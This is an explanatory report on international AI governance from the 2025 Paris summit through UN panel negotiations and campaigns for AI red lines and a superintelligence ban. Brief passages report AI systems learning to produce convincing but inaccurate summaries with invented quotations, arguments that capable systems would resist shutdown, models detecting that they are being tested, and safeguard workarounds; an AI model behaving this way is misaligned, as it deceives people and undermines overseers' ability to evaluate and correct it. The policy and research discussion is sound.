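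*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised Vance's speech as a rejection of European precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", in which companies may try new things without first asking a regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the speech as a sign of a widening international rift over AI.

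### The first International AI Safety Report

The scientific review that governments had ordered at Bletchley, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had come out on 29 January, after an interim version for Seoul. Yoshua Bengio led its 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member of the advisory panel. China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States chose Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype.

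Britain paid for the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report reviews research published before 5 December 2024, including some that had not been peer reviewed, and contains no original experiments. The writers looked for work that described its methods and limits and addressed objections fairly. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu AI commented on drafts, as did civil society groups. Where experts disagreed, the report describes the disagreement.

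The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from the wide use of AI and include job losses and dependence on a few models. The evidence was strongest for harms already under way, such as scams and fake sexual images, and was growing for hacking and biological weapons. In some tests, a model had written better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access, and one company had raised its rating of this risk from "low" to "medium".

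The International AI Safety Report found that no method could reliably stop a model from producing even overtly unsafe outputs, and that developers understood little about how their models worked inside. It also discussed hardware that might one day help governments check whether other countries were complying with an agreement, but found that no reliable version existed.

The experts disagreed most about how fast AI would advance and about loss of control. Some expected slow progress and others extremely rapid progress, largely because they differed on whether more computing power and data would overcome the weaknesses of existing systems. In a late note, Bengio reported that OpenAI's o3 model had just passed a test of abstract reasoning that he had until recently thought out of reach.

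On loss of control, there was broad consensus that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause it. Opinions on its likelihood over the following several years ranged from implausible to likely. One argument for concern is based on how developers train models with human feedback. In a study the report describes, people with limited time graded an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write more convincing but less accurate ones, some with invented quotations. People may find such errors harder to notice as tasks become more difficult. Another argument comes from mathematical models in which a capable system is better able to achieve almost any goal if nobody can interfere with it, and so has a reason to resist being switched off.

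Each argument has a weak point. Human feedback had also reduced some kinds of bad behaviour considerably, and AI tools may help people give better feedback. Some of the mathematical models unrealistically assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. They also depend on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which researchers cannot directly observe. Bengio's conclusion was less balanced than the report he chaired. "Without government intervention, I don't know how we're going to get through this," he said three days before the summit in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

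### How far the summit used the report

France had officially supported the report. In a joint foreword, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, promised "no adoption of this technology without safety" and said the report laid "the foundation for important discussions" in Paris. In the UK Government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, Chappaz called for the work to continue in the long term.

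Those discussions had little place in the main programme. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticised the organisers for pushing the report into a side event in a back room while featuring company executives prominently, and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a similar account. The Paris statement does not mention the report. AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency, published a more sympathetic account of the summit, which described the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with organisers who wanted "tools not rules". At one discussion, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain joked that the report was too long to read.

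The project survived its neglect in Paris because it depended on British money and its authors' willingness to continue, not on the summit's approval. The British government agreed to keep running the secretariat until the report had a permanent international home. The team published an update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that October, and in the second edition Bengio and colleagues described their work as a complement to the UN's new scientific panel.

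### The meetings around the summit

The official programme included four days of scientific and cultural events before the summit, with participants from about 100 countries. But RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* notes that the main hall had banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that no session was scheduled for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Participants arranged their own presentations on those frameworks and on new security threats, often in hotels. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes side events on frontier AI that focused particularly on loss of human control. Chinese experts also came to Paris to call for cooperation on AI risks, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh.

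Groups concerned with the environment and the public interest got more from the official summit than the safety researchers, who obtained one paragraph praising the earlier summits. The UN Environment Programme announced a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, launched with France and the UN's telecommunications agency. The summit statement welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use, a network to study its effects on jobs and a platform for public-interest projects. None of these initiatives limited what AI companies could do, but they created places where work on these issues could continue.

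### Did Paris abandon safety?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to address security risks, economic disruption and how to keep democracies ahead in AI, and he asked governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's statement, according to CSIS. Stephen Casper, one of the safety report's writers, compared Paris to a climate summit turned over to the fossil fuel industry, in a comment collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*.

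Besides a change of tone, these critics could point to a missed goal. Ministers in Seoul had planned to work out before the French summit which risks from frontier AI would be severe enough to need a joint response, but Paris produced no such thresholds. The companies had made more progress than the governments. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, but asked why France's Mistral had not published one.

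The critics did not all want the same alternative, and a summit could hardly have satisfied both Amodei and Ó hÉigeartaigh on China. Amodei's first concern was that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian countries, including by controlling the supply of chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh feared a race between the leading countries and hoped that a state such as Singapore could help the United States and China find common ground.

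Other observers were glad that the summit had moved away from Bletchley's agenda. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that loss of control was a far-fetched worry that had crowded out other concerns, and that Paris was right to set it aside. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the move away from existential threats, but they too thought the summit had missed its chance to improve global governance. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) noted that the focus had shifted from safety mostly to economic competition. The statement therefore disappointed people who cared about present harms as well as those who feared catastrophe.

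The best defence of France's wider agenda is that more countries took part. The Paris statement had roughly twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, and many of the additional governments had no frontier developers and little reason to attend a meeting only about frontier risks. Their support matters in the General Assembly, and in Paris they reaffirmed the plan for a UN scientific panel and dialogue. But the United States, whose companies build most frontier models, did not sign, and some of the wording that appealed to other countries may have contributed to that decision.

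Ó hÉigeartaigh argued, by contrast, that combining severe risks, inclusion and economic growth in one negotiation would weaken the results on all of them. He wrote that governments should handle frontier security separately, in a smaller process limited to the most advanced models, and that this narrower scope might make it easier for Washington to accept. India, the next host, kept the broad agenda, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

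## August 2025 to February 2026: the General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a dialogue

When leaders met in Paris in February 2025, diplomats in New York had already begun work on the scientific panel and the policy dialogue promised in the Global Digital Compact. Governments still had to decide who would choose the scientists, whether the scientists could recommend policies, and whether the dialogue would lead to a negotiated text. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks for eight months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote.

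### What the negotiators dropped

Early proposals gave the Panel a broader role than the final resolution did. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the early consultations, described a Panel that would anticipate future developments, offer "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies and start its own research on what poorer countries lacked. The resolution includes none of these tasks. The Panel's task under the resolution is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It therefore has no mandate to test frontier models itself and no right to demand unpublished results from the companies that built them.

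The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents businesses, had asked for part of this. It wanted the text to state clearly that the Panel would not conduct new research, and it questioned a clause in the first draft directing the Panel to identify "model biases". That clause and the word "capabilities", which the chamber had been content to keep, were later removed. Removing "capabilities" may matter little in practice, because the Panel can hardly assess a model's risks without discussing what the model can do.

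The second revision, on 4 June, added the limit on policy advice by making the yearly report "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may report that licensing reduced accidents in one country, for example, but may not tell other governments to adopt it. Guterres's earlier advisory body could make recommendations.

The drafts also changed the answers to two political questions: who would pick the members, and what governments would write together afterwards.

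| Draft (2025) | Who chooses the scientists | What follows from the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A co-chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
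| Third revision, 24 June | As on 4 June | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As on 4 June | A negotiated declaration |
| Resolution, 26 August | As on 4 June | Consultations to agree "common understandings" |

The May draft would also have created a "Plenary on AI", a new Assembly body meeting twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. CADE is a civil society project that follows digital diplomacy. The June draft, three weeks later, dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called it a "clear regression" because it gave people outside government less say in choosing the scientists. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc that represents most developing countries at the UN, said it could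 not support the June draft either, but for different reasons: it wanted a stronger role for states and more help with building national AI policies.

On 17 July the two ambassadors in charge, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), tried to settle the text by putting the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before the deadline. The deadline was 1 p.m. the next day. The text changed again after that, so at least one government presumably objected.

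The biggest late change was to the Dialogue. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the idea of a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance had been contentious, and that the declaration that replaced it was also dropped. Its replacement, "common understandings", could be almost anything, including a short list of topics.

In August, negotiators restored two provisions missing from the July draft: a limit of two members per nationality, and "due consideration" for candidates whom governments nominate. Both gave states some influence over the Panel's membership, but Iran had wanted much more. According to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025), Iran declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". Rahimi-Midani also complains that the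 negotiators invited companies, academics and civil society to only two sessions in eight months, of a couple of hours each.

The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) lists what the bloc had sought: help with capacity-building, a part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework. The bloc got a modest part in nominations and detailed language on capacity-building. But the resolution provides no new money for capacity-building and only encourages UN agencies to help within their existing resources.

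### How the Panel works

The Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications and recommends 40 people for the Panel, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires him to weigh expertise, disciplinary range, gender and geography, but sets no regional quotas. The March draft would have given each regional group an equal share of the 40 seats. UN employees are ineligible, and no company or university may have more than two people on the Panel. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.

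Under the nationality limit, the United States and China can hold at most four of the panel's 40 seats between them, despite their lead in building frontier models. Rahimi-Midani worries that such a rule could exclude some of the best researchers. But a panel made up mainly of Americans and Chinese would have had trouble persuading the other 191 member states that it belonged to them too.

The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the unpaid positions, and three UN offices reviewed the applications. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, 19 women and 21 men were selected from all five UN regions and from universities, companies, civil society and technical organisations.

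Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and appointed members must keep doing so. The June draft had only "encouraged" this. The stronger rule still does not bar someone with a financial interest in an AI company from serving on the panel, and the resolution names nobody to decide when a conflict is serious enough for a member to step aside.

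Each year the Panel produces one summary report and presents it at the Dialogue. It can also issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are needed, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs brief the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. The UN describes the Panel as an "early-warning system", although negotiators had removed that task from its mandate. Thematic briefs are the obvious way for the Panel to give such warnings, since a yearly report could miss a danger that emerges in a few weeks.

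Military AI is outside the Panel's scope. Early drafts mentioned this only in passing, but each later version made it more explicit, and the final text limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) asks how the two bodies will treat technology with both civilian and military uses. This question is hardest to answer for frontier models. The Panel can review evidence that a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, but it is less clear what the Panel may write about an army using the same model for the same purpose.

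Chatham House also raises the question of funding. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, including from companies. Donors' names must be public. The secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates, would apparently depend on these contributions. Some experts feared this would expose the Panel to corporate influence.

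### How the Panel differs from the climate panel

Supporters and critics quickly began calling the new body an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Both panels review existing research instead of doing their own and avoid prescribing policy.

But they are organised very differently. The IPCC, founded in 1988, is a body of 195 governments. They elect the scientists who lead its work, and hundreds of volunteer authors write the main reports over a cycle of roughly five to seven years. Before a report comes out, government delegates go through its summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, until everyone accepts the wording.

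The AI Panel's findings, by contrast, are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN. Its forty members can finish a report in months, and no government can delay it over a sentence it dislikes, which suits a technology that changes too fast for a five-year cycle. But governments that approve the IPCC's findings line by line cannot easily dismiss them in the next negotiation, and they make no such commitment to the AI Panel's findings. The panel's members are unpaid and have far less capacity than the IPCC's hundreds of authors, and they must cover jobs, languages and human rights as well as the risks of frontier models.

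### How the Dialogue works

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. All governments can attend, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The meeting consists of a plenary with a segment for ministers and other senior officials, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The resolution's list of subjects includes safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, open-source models, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. It does not mention frontier models or loss of control.

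The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed and one from a developing country. For 2026 they were the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary of what participants said. They issue it on their own responsibility, so governments do not negotiate its wording. The summary is therefore easy to produce and can include views that only a few countries hold, but a proposal's inclusion shows only that someone raised it.

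The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, because the Assembly has no power to do so itself and did not authorise the Dialogue to adopt rules. The ICC had welcomed non-binding outcomes because they would let participants compare what had worked instead of arguing over wording. The exception to this approach comes in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments on the "common understandings". These will inform the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, when it can also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

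The Dialogue launched with a ceremony in New York on 25 September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States stayed away, though Microsoft and Meta took part. The day before, an American official had told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

### The vote on the 40 members

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but when it met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the scientists, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 members did not vote, which is common in the Assembly and does not count as opposition.

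The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The charge of regulation is hard to defend against the Panel, which cannot regulate anything or even recommend that others do. It has more force against the Dialogue, because the consultations in 2027 could produce positions that some governments later write into law.

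Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The objection was an early test of the rules on conflicts of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without rejecting the rest. The UN's account of the meeting gives no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia for their positions.

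Several close American allies, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined the EU in a statement welcoming the Panel. But its supporters already disagreed about its main purpose. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, while China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

The General Assembly acted by consensus in August, so the United States did not have to state its objection. The February vote showed more clearly that the Panel had very broad support, but not from the United States. Washington could not stop the appointments, and on 3 March the Panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio was already leading the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

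### China's action plan and its proposed organisation

In July 2025, while the UN talks were still going on, China put forward its own programme. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. The plan came out three days after the United States promised, in a new AI strategy, to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

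CSIS notes that, on paper, the Chinese plan treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance and links rule-making to closing the digital divide, a cause China shares with the Group of 77. CSIS also sees self-interest in China's support for the UN, because rules made by consensus among all states would dilute American influence.

The proposed organisation could complement the UN bodies by paying for training and computing power, which developing countries had asked for in New York. The resolution left that funding to existing budgets and donors. But if the organisation also began to set standards, it would compete with the UN bodies, and China, as host and probable main funder, would have more say in it than in the 193-member General Assembly. In September 2025, Rahimi-Midani left open whether it would complement the UN bodies or compete with them. China's president, Xi Jinping, promoted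 the organisation again that autumn at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea. It was still a proposal then, at step 2 of the five-step scale.

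## 2025: scientists and campaigners press for red lines and a ban on superintelligence

While diplomats in New York were settling the rules for the UN's new Panel and Dialogue, scientists and campaigners were asking governments to agree on red lines, or things that states would prohibit. Neither UN body can adopt such red lines. In October 2025 another campaign asked for a ban on building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

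### How outsiders reach negotiators

Written comments on a draft have had the most visible effect on an official text. Negotiators removed the "model biases" clause from the UN Panel's draft mandate after the International Chamber of Commerce questioned it, though others may have objected too. The effect of submissions about broad priorities is harder to trace. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that more than 1,500 submissions arrived in the six months before the Geneva Dialogue of July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. One of the more detailed proposals, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from a New York University research centre, suggested six outcomes, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. But the Dialogue's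 co-chairs write its summary themselves, so a submission could influence the summary without changing anything governments had agreed.

Governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues decide what goes into it, but they do not control what governments do with it. According to the campaign website *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the 2026 edition recognised red lines as an emerging idea in AI governance. That may have made the idea more respectable, but there is no sign that any government changed a text because of it.

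Outsiders can also brief diplomats directly. On 24 September 2025, Yoshua Bengio addressed a Security Council debate on AI, where many speakers wanted formal limits on the military use of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Klare mentions no decision by the Council. Less visibly, campaigners talk to countries' missions, the offices that represent them at the UN. The organisers of the red lines campaign say they engaged diplomats from more than 20 countries in its first months, but they cite no official text that changed as a result.

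Campaigners hold side events where officials are already meeting. AI Safety Connect, which gathers policymakers, companies and academics at AI summits and the General Assembly, held a session in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The red lines campaigners also held a workshop in New Delhi. They had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the summit, but in their later account they mention only the workshop.

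Campaigners can publish an open letter without an invitation, but it is also the easiest approach to ignore. Silicon Valley did not heed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The British government's paper for Bletchley included a conditional pause, but the letter may not have been the source, because METR had been developing that idea separately.

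### Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from rival countries can also agree on a text and take it to their governments. The Pugwash conferences did this for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing several arms control treaties and compares them with the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The comparison is not independent, since Noema's publisher co-hosted one of the dialogues.

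Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the series in October 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
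|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on emergency preparedness, safety assurances from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks |
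| London, 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing meeting produced the version of red lines that later campaigns borrowed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* called for a ban on systems that can autonomously replicate or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. It also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, so the text had some support in China's industry as well as its universities.

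The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. No published Chinese text credits the scientists with a change of policy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford. It is unclear whether he meant what safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggests a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power. The dialogues may have influenced this language, but the only evidence is that they came first.

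### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, Maria Ressa, later co-chair of the UN Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The call brought red lines to a much wider audience. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which works on AI governance, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

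More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the campaign now counts over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the agency that enforces the chemical weapons ban. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. So did Yao, Zhang and other leading Chinese researchers. The 11 heads of state and ministers on the list have all left office, so they can sign without committing a government.

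The signatories want an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They do not endorse particular lines, but the organisers offer examples, which they divide into bans on uses (what people may do with AI) and bans on behaviours (what a system does or is able to do).

| Suggested ban | Kind | Precedent the organisers cite |
|---|---|---|
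| Letting AI make nuclear launch decisions | Use | American-Chinese agreement of 2024 |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | None |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | UNESCO recommendation of 2021 |
| AI posing as a human without saying so | Use | None |
| Sexual abuse images of children, and hidden manipulation of minors | Use | None |
| Mass manipulation by AI that is more persuasive than human experts | Use | None |
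| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | OpenAI's own safety framework |
| Systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Biological and chemical weapons treaties |
| Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Behaviour | The scientists' statement from Beijing |
| Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Behaviour | Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text by experts and civil society |

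Governments have already agreed that some uses of AI should be ruled out. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The precedents for limits on behaviours specific to advanced AI, such as self-replication, come instead from scientists, campaigners and companies.

### Why it is harder to ban a behaviour

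A state can promise never to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and can keep that promise however capable the computer is. Other states may struggle to check whether it has done so, but everyone can understand what would break the promise.

A ban on self-replication is less clear. The Beijing scientists wrote that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted by Silicon UK. Ordinary internet services automatically start extra copies of a program when demand rises, so copying alone cannot be what the ban forbids. The phrase "be able to" would also cover a model that could copy itself but never does. Ability also depends on circumstances, since a model may fail at a task alone but succeed with internet access, better tools and more time. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, and the exception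 for human approval would allow this as long as a person had authorised the work.

Even with better wording, governments would need a way to tell whether a model had crossed the line. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this problem. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutions. They left policy aside and agreed on what safety researchers should work on: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Their list included developing technical "red lines" or risk thresholds. They argued that rivals could cooperate on some of this research, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share safety information, because an accident hurts the whole industry and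 the research gives away little commercial advantage.

A year later, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, again called for clear red lines that testers could apply to loss of control. They found that existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, because a different prompt or tool might produce something worse than the testers saw. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developers', because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

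The effect of red lines therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The Beijing scientists wanted developers to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. If governments applied that standard strictly, developers probably could not release any frontier model today. If regulators instead had to prove that a model had crossed a line, some dangerous models would be released. Negotiators would have to agree on a level of confidence between these two standards, and the Global Call does not suggest one.

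### What became of the deadline

The organisers' plan for 2026 was more modest than their headline demand. They suggested that the UN Panel publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines, that states endorse some lines in New Delhi, and that the Geneva Dialogue include them in an outcome document. By December, either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them, so even if the plan had succeeded, the year could have ended with no rules in operation.

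By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the Call demanded. On 24 November Guterres asked them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline is almost eleven months later than the Call's.

The idea had gained some official support in the meantime. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). His call puts a general agreement on red lines at step 2 of the five-step scale, official speech. Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of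 frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Mandatory testing could help governments enforce red lines, but would not itself prohibit anything.

A year after the launch, two of the Call's organisers narrowed their request. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, which was only one of the Call's original examples.

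### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, started a separate campaign on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the project has "strong public buy-in" and there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

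More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities signed on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures that autumn, and the statement's own page later showed 71,390. The institute's list of its letters gives 134,015, presumably a more recent count. The mix of signatories shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, at least in the United States, but they are not a representative sample of the public.

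The prohibition has no end date, unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, and the people who want to build superintelligence would have to meet the conditions for lifting it. It also does not cover ordinary AI products, which may help explain why such a wide range of people could support it.

The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists. Experts disagree so widely about loss of control that a sceptical minority could keep the ban in place for decades, or a government eager to build superintelligence could declare the matter settled. The statement also does not specify whose "public buy-in" is required. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a poll that the institute released with the statement to show that Americans do not want superintelligence, but the consequences would reach every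 country.

A ban on *developing* superintelligence also poses a practical difficulty, because it has to stop a project before anyone can test whether the result is superintelligent. Governments would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power a project uses or its success at automating AI research. Researchers have since drafted treaties that try to fill in these details.

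Governments have responded more cautiously. After leaders called for pacing and coordination at the General Assembly in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on the institute's behalf but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

### Objections and replies

The Global Call does not specify what it would forbid. The organisers say scientists and diplomats should define the lines together. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, argued at the launch that countries still divided over how to use AI could start by agreeing on what it "must never do", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). This openness helps explain how OpenAI's chief scientist and the protest group PauseAI could support the same text, but it left the hardest work, defining the lines, for the 15 months before the deadline.

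The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six concerns came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is useful evidence about which subjects to negotiate first. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. It is also much easier to agree that cyberattacks are a concern than to agree on which model is too dangerous to release.

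Enforcement is another weakness. The campaign proposes a treaty to harmonise the rules, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the IAEA, that checks compliance. The Venice dialogue also worked on ways to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The campaign's design is reasonable, but it depends on powers that governments have not yet granted. The organisers point to the treaty banning landmines, which middle-sized countries and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. That precedent is less helpful here because a country can clear its own minefields but cannot control how an American or Chinese company trains a model.

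Some critics think that warnings about catastrophe distract from harms already under way. The Tech Policy Press article that welcomed the Paris summit's change of agenda made this argument about loss of control. The Call covers present harms, including mass surveillance and sexual images of children, so the criticism applies better to the superintelligence statement, which addresses only superintelligence. But every subject added to a list of red lines gives some state another reason to object, and governments can ban abuse images through ordinary criminal law without waiting for a treaty on frontier AI.

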